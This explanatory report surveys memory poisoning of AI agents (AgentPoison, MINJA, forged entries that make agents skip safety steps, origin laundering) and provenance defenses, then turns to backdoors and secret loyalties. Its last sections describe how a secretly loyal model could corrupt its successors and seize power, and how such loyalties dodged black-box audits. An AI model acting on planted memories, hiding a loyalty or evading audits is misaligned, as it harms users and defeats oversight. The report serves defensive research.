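The European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to make their output identifiable. This requirement became enforceable in August 2026 and has an accompanying Code of Practice. Companies can use a watermark or digitally signed metadata, of which C2PA is the best-known form (Goedecke, *C2PA only works if everything is signed*). Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, reports that the EU rules led Anthropic to add watermarks to text from its models.

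The EU duty concerns where content comes from, so a company complies by marking truthful and deceptive AI illustrations in the same way. A person who wants to deceive can look for a generator that adds no mark.

Compliance had a long way to go. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey, from before the duty took effect, in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 38% of AI images had a detectable watermark and no real photographs did. If a viewer initially gave a picture a 20% chance of being AI-generated, the absence of a watermark would lower that to

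(0.62 × 0.2) / (0.62 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) ≈ 13%.

If 95% of AI images had a watermark, the figure would fall to about 1%. The duty could therefore make a missing watermark much more informative, as long as forgers didn't switch to unmarked generators or learn to remove the marks. Goedecke argues that signed metadata also depends on wide adoption, and works only if everything is signed.

Wide adoption can put people who need to stay anonymous at risk. Masnick retells a scenario from a WITNESS report about a documentary filmmaker who wants to secretly pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters. Her distributors require C2PA software, which asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. She has used no AI, but a credential attached to the footage might identify her. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI and helped work on the EU's code.

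## Signed entries in agent memory

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools, such as a web browser or an email account. A camera signs a photograph once, but an agent's memory gains entries after almost every task, and the agent usually writes them itself. A signature can show that an entry came through the agent's normal channel and that nobody has changed it since, but attackers can send false entries through the same channel.

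### What agents remember and who can write it

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. An agent therefore needs persistent memory, a store outside the model, such as a folder of files or a database. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, the company's Claude models can create, edit and delete files that remain between sessions. Most memory systems follow a similar cycle:

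1. Before a task, the system searches for entries related to the user's request and adds them to the model's prompt.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. The system stores what happened, often after a model has condensed it into a few facts.

Several parties may be able to write to the same memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores shared by several agents, some with read-only access and others with write access. A log shows which agent and session each entry came from, but the agent may have taken the content from another source, such as a web page. Plugins and staff with database access may also be able to write entries.

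Outsiders can write to memory indirectly by putting text where an agent will read it. In a 60-day review of links in emails, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. These buttons opened the user's assistant with a prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses, and the prompts' success varied between assistants.

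OWASP, a nonprofit organization for software security, lists memory poisoning among its top ten risks for agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Because of the flaw, a routine developer task could leave malicious instructions in the agent's memory.

### How one entry affects many sessions

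Suppose an email falsely states that the user wants every invoice copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the statement as a preference might also leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its prompt.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five open-source memory systems. The researchers added one harmful instruction to a tool result in the first task of a sequence, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model. The agent followed the instruction in at least one later task in 15–46% of sequences, depending on the memory system. When the researchers used another model to refine the instruction for each system, the range rose to 30–71%.

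The harmful content also spread within memory. When an agent followed the instruction, the memory system could record that action as a new entry. Later searches might return both entries, making the instruction look like an established practice.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the agent had about 50 earlier conversations in memory and worked on a mixture of tasks, it followed the refined instruction in at most 5% of later tasks. It never did so with one memory system, but with another it still did so at least once in 45% of sequences.

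### AgentPoison and MINJA

Early research on memory poisoning assumed that the attacker could write to the store directly. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a few entries, less than 0.1% of the store, that the agent would retrieve when a request contained a chosen trigger. When the trigger appeared, the agent retrieved a planted entry in 82% of cases and the attack achieved its final goal in 63%. Without the trigger, the agent worked almost normally. The effect resembles a backdoor in a model, but the attacker does not change the weights, so a signature on them remains valid.

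MINJA, short for Memory Injection Attack, needs no direct access to the agent's memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker is an ordinary user whose conversations go into the same memory as everyone else's. The attacker asks a series of questions that lead the agent to store records confusing one person or product with another. In a medical system, a later question about patient A could then bring up patient B's prescription.

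The attack placed its records in memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended false reasoning in 76.8%. The agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both now old models. The agents wrote the harmful records themselves, so a system that signed their entries would have signed these too.

### SMSR: a tag on every entry

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, presented a defense in June 2026 that combines signed entries with random retrieval. The name stands for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval. The "signature" is a keyed hash, which a trusted server computes for each new entry:

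tag = HMACₖ(content ‖ session ‖ time).

The server keeps the key *K* secret. Before the agent uses an entry, the system checks the tag and discards the entry if the tag is invalid.

According to Sharma's security proposition, an attacker who can write to the database but does not have *K* has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a valid tag for an entry. This assumes that HMAC-SHA256 tags look random to anyone without the key. As with Modelstamp's keyed hash, an outdated entry with its original tag would still pass. The tags also can't reveal that someone has deleted an entry.

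Sharma tested the tags on a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that answered 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, such as how much an employee may spend without approval. False policies written directly into the database misled the agent in 93–100% of cases without the tags and in none with them. When a legitimate user stored the false policies through the agent, the policies received valid tags and still misled it in 93–100% of cases.

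### Random retrieval as a second layer

The second part of SMSR limits what a few false entries with valid tags can do:

1. The system finds the 20 most relevant entries with valid tags.
2. It draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times.
3. Another model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
4. The system returns an answer with the most common label.

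If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw has a 5/20, or ¼, chance of including it. In Sharma's proof, the malicious answer can win only if at least three of the five draws include the false entry. The probability of that is

10(¼)³(¾)² + 5(¼)⁴(¾) + (¼)⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

Sharma calls this limit a certificate because it holds no matter how persuasive the false entry is. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. Sharma also tested a version of MINJA in which the agent wrote and signed the false entry itself. Every one of these entries reached the pool of candidates, but random retrieval cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

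The limit rises to 40% with two false entries and 68% with three. Keeping it below 10% with three false entries would take a pool of 57 entries. The method also needs ten model calls per question instead of one.

The labels are another weakness, because each test question had a known correct answer and a known malicious one, which a company would rarely have for a live question. A model that could reliably recognize malicious answers could reject them without a vote. The proof also needs a rule for ties, because two malicious answers out of five can share first place when there are three possible labels.

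### When an authorized writer stores a falsehood

Suppose a trucking company's agent has to look up a bridge's current weight limit before it sends a truck across. An attacker takes over a plugin that has permission to write to the agent's memory and adds an entry stating that the agent has already checked this bridge. The server gives the entry a valid tag because the plugin is an authorized writer. The agent mistakes the entry for its own record and skips the lookup.

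A "confused deputy" is a legitimate program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested such cases with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. But when a validly signed record contained a request for a deletion in a folder where the agent was allowed to delete files, the agent carried it out in 31 of 42 trials. A separate check on the agent's permissions blocked all 83 attempts to delete files elsewhere.

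The false entry about the bridge is an example of forged reasoning, in which the attacker invents a record of the agent's own earlier work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the attack. The forged entries stated that a safety step was already complete. Agents handling medical records skipped the step in every trial, on all three models tested. A question-answering agent skipped it in 52% of trials and a shopping agent in 48%. These rates were probably lower because the two agents' prompts also contained search results or product details that competed with the forged entries.

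Karamchandani and colleagues also built SENTINEL, a filter that examines the wording of new entries. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6%, but gave no significant protection in their preliminary test against an attacker who knew how it worked. Later tests by other researchers confirmed this failure. A forged entry and a genuine one can have the same content, so the text alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

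### Proof-of-Execution Memory

In August 2026, Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, proposed ignoring the wording and checking whether the safety step had actually run. Their system, PoEM, keeps a separate log, or ledger, which only the trusted program that carries out the agent's actions can write to. When a safety step runs, this program adds an event. The trucking agent's ledger might look like this, with shortened tags:

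```
action        subject       step   previous tag   tag
check limit   Old Bridge    4      GENESIS        7c1e...
check limit   Mill Bridge   9      7c1e...        d052...
```

The program calculates the tag of event *i* as

mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ pᵢ), where pᵢ = mᵢ₋₁.

Here *a* is the action, *x* its subject, *s* the step number and *p* the previous event's tag. The first event uses a fixed value, GENESIS, in place of a previous tag. The trusted program holds the key *k*. Because each tag depends on the one before it, an attacker without the key can't alter or insert an event, or remove one from the middle, without breaking the chain. Removing the newest events would leave a valid chain, but the only effect would be that the agent repeats some checks.

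When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, PoEM does the following:

1. It recalculates every tag in the ledger. If any tag is wrong, it runs the safety step.
2. It looks for an event with the same action and the same subject.
3. If it finds one, it allows the agent to skip the step. Otherwise, it runs the step.

The forged entry about the bridge can still lead the agent to propose skipping the lookup, but PoEM finds no matching event and runs the lookup anyway.

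### How PoEM compared with five alternatives

Rahman and Kim tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B in three scenarios. One agent had to validate the source of a medical record before storing it, another had to verify a claim before answering a question, and the third had to confirm a purchase with the user. An attack counted as successful if the agent performed the safety step with a clean memory but skipped it with a poisoned one.

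Without a defense, forgeries reworded to avoid SENTINEL succeeded in 295 of 300 trials on GPT-4o, 294 of 300 on GPT-4o-mini and 133 of 300 on Llama. With PoEM, none succeeded on any of the three models. PoEM also stopped all the forgeries in their original wording, which had succeeded in every trial without a defense.

A separate set of trials compared six conditions, including no defense at all. The first three columns of figures show how often the reworded forgeries succeeded. The last shows how often agents could skip a step that had really run, across the three models:

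| Defense | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL's wording filter | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Rejecting entries that look unusual | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signed entries | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always running the safety step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signatures gave almost no protection because the attacker used an authorized writer, so every forged entry had a valid signature. Always running the safety step was as secure as PoEM but lost the time that memory is supposed to save. That might be worthwhile for a quick lookup, but less so for a step that interrupts the user.

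PoEM never blocked a skip when the ledger contained a matching event, so it had no false positives in any of the nine combinations of model and scenario. SENTINEL wrongly rejected about a third of the legitimate cases. Karamchandani and colleagues had found no false positives in 326 ordinary entries, but Rahman and Kim included genuine entries in the style of an audit log, which resemble the forgeries. SENTINEL's error rate in practice would depend on how often agents write such entries.

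PoEM's zeros follow almost directly from its design. The attack trials contained no matching event, so the system had to run the safety step whatever the model decided. The trials are therefore better evidence that the program works as designed than that no attacker could get around it. PoEM also blocked Rahman and Kim's attempts to forge a ledger event without the key and to use a real event for a different subject. With 1,000 events in the ledger, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time one model call takes.

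All three models date from 2024 and are several generations behind current ones. Rahman and Kim suggest that the threat grows with a model's ability, since the reworded forgeries worked better on the two GPT models than on Llama. Three models, two of them closely related, are too few to establish a trend. Newer models might be harder or easier to fool with forged memories. PoEM's result should carry over to newer models better than the attack's success rate, because its check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

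### What the ledger does not cover

PoEM protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. If the trucking company guards the weight-limit lookup but not the choice of fuel supplier, a forged entry can still send the agent to a dishonest supplier. Developers therefore have to list the dangerous decisions in advance, and for each one they need a step that a program can record.

An event in the ledger also never expires. If the agent checked the bridge in March and the county lowered the limit in June, PoEM would still allow the agent to skip the lookup in July. Rahman and Kim recommend an expiry date or a repeat check where the facts can change.

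The event format does not record a check's result, so a reader of the ledger cannot tell whether the check passed or found a problem. A developer could fix this by recording only successful checks or by adding a field for the result. Even then, the event would not show that the limit in the county's database was correct.

### Tool outputs and other unsigned channels

Signing memory also leaves the agent's other inputs unprotected. Leong pointed out in August 2026 that an attacker can put the same false instruction in a fake tool result, which enters the model's prompt without passing the memory check. The paper's October revision withdrew the attack rates for this channel because the underlying records were missing. The weakness still follows from the design, since the check examines only memory entries.

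A tool result can also become a memory. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the harmful instruction arrived in a tool result, and the memory systems stored it through their normal process. If those systems had signed their entries, the signatures would have been valid.

Leong recommends applying the admission check to every untrusted source. This would, for instance, stop an attacker from impersonating the company's browser tool. But if the real tool fetches a malicious page and signs the result, the signature is genuine and shows only that the tool fetched the page. The system would also need to record that the page was untrusted and keep that label attached to whatever the agent stores from it.

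*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that only a handful of systems from 2026 enforce provenance when writing to memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) explains that a provenance label can also disappear when an agent rewrites a page in its own words.

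## Tracking the origin of what an agent remembers

Several designs from 2026 are meant to keep an "untrusted" label attached when an agent rewrites outside content as its own note. They differ mainly in how they determine where an entry came from.

### Labels based on the channel

The simplest way to assign a trust label is to look only at the channel through which an entry arrives. Yedidel Louck of Ariel University, in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses four channels:

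| Channel | What an entry may do |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions | Justify a consequential action, such as a payment |
| A trusted tool | Justify a consequential action |
| The agent's own notes | Inform an answer |
| Web pages, documents and other outside content | Appear in an answer with its source, but not justify an action |

The software that assigns the label never judges the content, so an attacker can't change the label with clever wording. This also means the label doesn't show whether an entry is true. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) notes that an untrusted entry may be accurate and a trusted one may be wrong.

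### How a web page becomes the agent's own note

Louck gives an example of how the label can disappear:

1. While researching a task, an agent reads a web page that says to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The system labels the page as outside content.
2. The agent saves this advice in its own words. Because the agent wrote the note, the system labels it as the agent's own.
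3. Weeks later, the user asks about backups. The agent finds the note, treats it as its own knowledge and sends the customer list to the attacker.

The loss of the "untrusted" label in step 2 is called origin laundering. Louck describes two other ways to get the same result. A trusted tool can repeat an attacker's text, as when a company's search tool returns a malicious page. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places, so that the repetition looks like independent confirmation.

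Labels written into the text can disappear even without an attack. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested whether a note that a claim is unverified survives when the text is condensed. Five ordinary summarizers kept the claim but lost the note's meaning in 10–13% of cases, and five small language models that compressed memories did so in 36–90%. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found a related weakness in several coding agents, which could mistake outside text for the user's words after condensing a long conversation.

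### MemLineage: a graph of influences

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) proposed recording how each memory came about. Each writer, such as the user, the agent or a tool, signs entries with its own key. The system adds a digest for each entry to a Merkle log. Deleting an entry adds a deletion record and leaves the original digest in place. Such protection is unusual. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, found little reporting of tamper-evident records of what agents did.

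MemLineage also records which earlier entries were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one. These are the new entry's parents. A weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 estimates how much each parent *p* influenced the new entry *c*.

Every entry has a level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones and 3 for outside content. The system calculates the level of a new entry as

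level(*c*) = max { level(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *c* and *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }.

The new entry therefore gets the level of the least trusted parent whose weight exceeds the threshold τ. If no parent's weight exceeds τ, the entry gets level 0 and counts as trusted.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain of entries in which every weight exceeds τ. The proof is a short induction, since each entry passes on at least its own level to the next. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights are right.

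Suppose the agent summarizes a web page, later summarizes its summary, and so on. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step:

0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

With a threshold of τ = 0.3, the first four notes remain at level 3, but the fifth drops to level 0. A lower threshold would keep the label longer.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every parent a weight of 1. This keeps the label through any number of summaries but also marks notes that an untrusted parent barely influenced. A second language model could estimate the weights instead, though an attacker might manipulate that model too. Either way, the weights measure influence, not evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

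Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an email, MemLineage checks the levels of the memories that led to it. It can block the action, ask the user or replace a suspicious value with one from a trusted source.

### How MemLineage performed

Ouyang and Hou first ran three scripted attacks, giving every parent a weight of 1:

| Attack | No defense | Signatures and log only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
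| An entry from a writer without a registered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A false record saved under the agent's key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent's own summary of outside content | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

The scripts used no live language model, so each cell shows how the mechanism works rather than how often an attack would succeed. In a live test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent summarized an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in a later one. The agent took the unauthorized action in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

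Another test used six banking tasks and an agent set up to trust instructions in tool results. The attack succeeded in all six tasks without a defense and in none with MemLineage. When MemLineage only blocked the attacker's payments, the agent completed two of the user's six tasks. When it could also replace the attacker's payment details with those from a trusted bill, the agent completed four. The researchers labeled the bill as trusted themselves, but in real use a bank or invoicing service would have to supply that label.

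The cryptography and label checks took less than a millisecond per operation, which is negligible beside a call to a language model.

Ouyang and Hou also found three ways to get past the default settings. The agent can write a note without recording its untrusted parent, an attacker can lower that parent's weight below the threshold, or the weight can shrink over a long chain of summaries. Stricter settings stopped all three in further scripted tests. But a rule that entries without parents can't justify sensitive actions also blocked a legitimate reminder the user had saved directly.

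### Louck's theorem

Louck argued in June 2026 that such weaknesses are inherent in any defense that decides from an entry's content or from a record of its derivation that an attacker can influence. The argument rests on a definition of malleability. Let *D*(*x*) be the label that a defense gives to memory *x*, with the labels ordered

untrusted < agent < trusted.

Let *t* be any sequence of the three laundering routes. The defense is malleable if, for some *x* and *t*,

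*D*(*t*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*).

In other words, an attacker can raise an entry's authority without the consent of the user or any trusted source. A defense is non-malleable if it always prevents this.

The security condition is that no entry of untrusted origin may cause a consequential action unless at least *k* independent trusted sources confirm it, or the user authorizes that exact action. Louck states three results:

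- A defense that relies on content, or on a derivation record that depends on content, is malleable and can violate the condition.
- A system that does not fix an entry's origin at the time of writing can violate the condition.
- A system satisfies the condition if it fixes the origin at writing, passes untrusted labels on to derived entries, and raises authority only through independent confirmation or the user's authorization.

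Louck modeled an agent's memory in TLA⁺, a language for describing how systems behave, and had a program examine every state the model could reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and *k* = 2. The program found violations for the defenses in the first two results, such as the agent storing an untrusted entry, paraphrasing it and acting on it. It found none in the 3,270 states it examined for the third result.

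To extend the third result to larger systems, Louck used the program to check that no single step could turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The argument that this holds for any number of memories and sessions was made by hand.

All three results assume that the software labels every entry correctly when it arrives, from a channel it has authenticated. A compromised trusted tool would break this assumption. Requiring two sources limits the damage if one of them wrongly confirms an attacker's claim. But Louck's system lets a value directly from a trusted tool justify an action without confirmation, so one compromised tool could still be enough to justify an action the attacker wants.

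In the backup example, the note would inherit the web page's untrusted label. The agent could mention the address in an answer, but it could send the list there only if the user approved or if independent sources, such as an internal registry and a separate supplier database, listed the address. Two copies of the same web page would not count as independent sources.

### Comparing the two approaches

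Louck tested several kinds of defense on eight language models, mostly from 2025:

| Basis of the defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 68% |
| Content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation history | 0% | 47% |
| Origin fixed at writing | 0% | 0% |

Fixing the origin did not block any legitimate action that had enough confirmation. If an action's only support was a single untrusted source, the user had to approve it. How often users would have to do this in daily use depends on how many independent trusted sources a company has.

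These results seem to contradict Ouyang and Hou's, in which MemLineage blocked a laundered summary. Ouyang and Hou gave every parent a weight of 1, which preserved the link between the summary and the web page. Louck's version of the derivation-history defense lost that link when the agent summarized the page, and it then treated the summary as trusted. A stricter version that blocked entries of unclear origin stopped this attack, but it still failed in 74% of cases where a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text.

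Louck's system also passes labels from sources to notes, so it needs some record of what each note was derived from. The theorem rules out records that an attacker can alter or erase through the text. MemLineage with every weight set to 1 comes close to Louck's rule if the software reliably records all the parents. Louck accepts that a derivation system with origin labels an attacker can't remove would be a version of the same design.

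### The non-amplification firewall

In July 2026, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, presented a similar defense that labels individual claims within a memory. Their rule is that summarizing may preserve information but must not increase its authority. For a claim *q*,

authority(*q*) ≤ min { authority(*o*) : *o* is a source of *q* }.

This resembles Biba's low-water mark, but it can give two parts of one note different levels of authority. If the user asks for weekly backups and a web page supplies the address, the schedule keeps the user's authority while the address has only the web page's.

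The firewall ranks sources from least to most trusted: unknown sources, external content, trusted tools, the user's history, recorded user confirmations and the system itself. It sets a minimum rank for each type of action. External content is enough to justify a search, and the user's history is enough to open a saved workflow. Sending a message, buying something or changing a password requires a recorded confirmation from the user for that target. Unlike in Louck's system, two independent sources cannot replace that confirmation.

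The firewall finds the relevant memories by comparing details of the proposed action, such as an account or email address, with stored records. If the match is unclear, it uses the least trusted candidate.

In a test with summaries from the language model Qwen2.5-14B, 28 of 30 attacks (93.3%) succeeded without a defense and none succeeded with the firewall. All 12 legitimate actions went ahead. The researchers gave a recorded confirmation to every legitimate action and to none of the attacks, so the result mostly confirms that the firewall applied its rule correctly.

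Another result shows that attack success rates alone can mislead. With a smaller model, only 8.3% of attacks on one set of tasks succeeded, but 99.0% of the summaries made outside content look like the user's own history, and a different agent might have acted on them.

Xu and colleagues also tested the firewall with missing labels and forged confirmations. With 20% of the labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the firewall allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When an attacker could forge 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

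### False statements that contain no instructions

Louck's system and the firewall control what an agent does, but neither prevents a false memory from influencing an ordinary answer. Karunanidhi measured this problem in August 2026 using Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. For each of 120 questions, another language model wrote three short exchanges asserting a false answer. For example, if a user had 20 Spotify playlists, the exchanges might say 15. These 360 memories contained no instructions or hidden triggers, and nobody refined them to beat the search system.

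False memories made up 1.2% of the stored memories, yet they cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory ranked first in the search results for every question, and false memories filled 20% of the text the agent retrieved.

Aegis screens new entries for malicious content. In a separate test, this screening caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in outside content, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. A sentence that mentions 15 playlists looks the same whether the number is right or wrong, so a screen would need other evidence of the correct number to catch an error.

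### Why the default provenance weight did nothing

Aegis also uses provenance to rank memories when it searches for them:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + other terms.

Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for untrusted content. Suppose a genuine memory has similarity *s* and a false one, worded more like the question, has similarity *s* + *a*. If the other terms are equal, the genuine memory ranks higher only if

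*w*ₛ*s* + 0.7*w*ₜ > *w*ₛ(*s* + *a*), or *a* < 0.7*w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

The default weights were *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, so provenance could make up for a similarity advantage of at most

0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175.

The false statements had an advantage of 0.32. Accuracy with the default weights was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.300 without any provenance weight.

Karunanidhi then tried *w*ₜ = 0.35 and *w*ₛ = 0.45, which raised the limit to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 0.475. In this test, however, only the false statements carried the untrusted label, which almost gave the system an answer key. Two further tests removed that advantage:

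| What was untrusted | Accuracy without a provenance weight | Accuracy with the heavier weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false statements | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| The false statements and much more harmless content | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| The true answers, with no false statements present | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

In the middle row, about 94% of the untrusted content was harmless, but none of it contained an answer. The heavier weight still helped because it pushed these distractions down the rankings along with the false statements. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.7000 as an upper limit on the benefit.

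In the last row, the same penalty removed the answers themselves. An untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly scores 1 × 0.45 = 0.45, before the other terms. A trusted memory with a similarity of only 0.46 scores

0.45 × 0.46 + 0.35 × 0.7 ≈ 0.452.

Aegis retrieved 15 memories per question, so 15 loosely related trusted memories were enough to exclude the correct one, which happened for all 120 questions. The agent usually said that it didn't know, which is safer than a false answer but makes the memory useless. An attacker could exploit this by getting genuine information into memory through an untrusted channel. A company could cause the same failure by labeling a good source too cautiously.

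Few real systems would receive every answer through an untrusted channel. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the answers arrived that way, the system would be unable to answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) found no measurable loss of accuracy from a provenance check during ordinary conversations. But the system it tested treated every message as coming from the user, so the check never blocked anything.

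### A quota for untrusted memories

Karunanidhi concludes that no provenance weight in this kind of formula would work well, because a weight large enough to overcome an attacker's similarity advantage would also exclude useful outside information. The experiments tested only two settings in one memory system, so the argument against intermediate weights is based on the formula's arithmetic.

Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota that would reserve some of the retrieved text for untrusted memories and cap their share. A closely worded false statement could not exceed the cap, and a genuine answer from the web could still appear.

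In the main experiment, the three false statements about each question took three of the 15 places, so a quota of three would have let them all in. A quota of one would have admitted at most one, but left little room for useful outside information. Karunanidhi has not built or tested the quota, and notes that it would still depend on correct labels.

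## Which alignment threats each kind of provenance addresses

An alignment threat is a way for an AI system to come to act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, or for those people to lose the ability to notice when it does. Provenance is most useful when an attacker has to change something without permission. It is less useful when a model becomes dangerous without any such change, or when the attacker has permission to make the change.

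Provenance can prevent harm if software rejects a bad object before anyone uses it. It can also reveal an attack in progress or help investigators trace one afterwards, but it does nothing against some threats.

### Deterrence, recall and investigation

The best case for provenance is that it helps with deterrence and inventory, even if it can't stop an attack. According to SLSA, signed build records should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, because evading the records takes a deliberate attack. The records also give an organization an inventory of its software, which helps it find and rebuild affected packages.

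A small calculation shows when deterrence works. Let *g* be what an attacker gains, *c* what the attacker loses if caught, and *q* the probability of being caught. The attack is a bad bet if

*q* × *c* > *g*.

The probability of catching an attacker is *q* = *d* × *t*, where *d* is the probability that somebody notices the harm and *t* is the probability that the evidence then leads to the right person. Provenance mostly raises *t*. Suppose, using invented figures, that better records raise *t* from 20% to 90%. If people notice 80% of attacks, *q* rises from 16% to 72%. If they notice only 5%, *q* rises from 1% to 4.5%, which may not deter anyone.

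The consequences of being caught also vary by attacker. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect an employee to face criminal prosecution, but a government to face only diplomatic damage and perhaps sanctions. They also consider governments the most likely attackers.

### An outsider alters or swaps the weights

An outsider has no authorized role at the company that develops or runs the model. Such an attacker might edit the stored weights or replace the genuine model with a harmful one they trained elsewhere.

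A server that checks the developer's signature whenever it loads a model will refuse altered or substituted files, assuming that the attacker can't use the developer's signing key or switch off the check. An intruder who has stolen an engineer's login may be able to do either, which would put them in much the same position as an insider.

Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints the most promising defense against swaps. They also recommend regularly comparing the hash of the running model with that of the approved one. This is much harder during training because the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed hash to compare against.

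Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that the organization itself calls rough, describes three levels of protection at AI companies:

| | Prevents swaps of widely used models | Audits the trained model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

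The note's author suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were at Plan C. In that situation an attacker doesn't need to poison any data, because they can wait for the company to audit a clean model and then replace it with an unaudited one. Replacing the system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its model) could have a similar effect, and a signature on the weights does not cover the prompt.

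In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all text that its models exchange with other internal systems, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

The company can easily recover from a swap by reloading the signed original. Identifying the attacker is harder, because a failed check shows that the files are wrong but not who replaced them. Investigators need access logs for that.

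### An insider plants a backdoor or secret loyalty

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the systems that produce the model, from a contractor to the chief executive. An insider might plant a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular party, known as the principal. The definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties* requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose and that the model's users, operators and auditors don't know about it.

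Such a loyalty can be narrow, like an ordinary backdoor, with one password that triggers one harmful action. A model with a broad loyalty looks for opportunities in every conversation, without needing a password, and chooses its own methods.

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought argued in 2025 that secret loyalty to an institution's leader is a major risk factor for coups carried out with AI. Forethought's later note describes how one compromised model could lead to a seizure of power:

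1. AI systems take over nearly all of a company's AI research.
2. A secretly loyal model tampers with the training of its successors, so that they share its loyalty.
3. Eventually all the company's most capable systems serve the same principal, and they seize power.

The note expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first experimental models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained three versions of the open language model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views, even toward violence or sabotage, if acting on those views would benefit a certain politician. The models did so in about 70% of such conversations, but in at most 1% of those where a different politician would benefit.

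Auditors who could only prompt the models found nothing with five standard techniques, even when they knew the kind of situation that activated the loyalty. When they instead knew the politician's name, the best result for any technique on any of the three models was 17%.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger used another language model to rate how concerning random training conversations were. It picked out poisoned examples even when only about 3% of the data was poisoned, though it raised more false alarms than it did at higher percentages.

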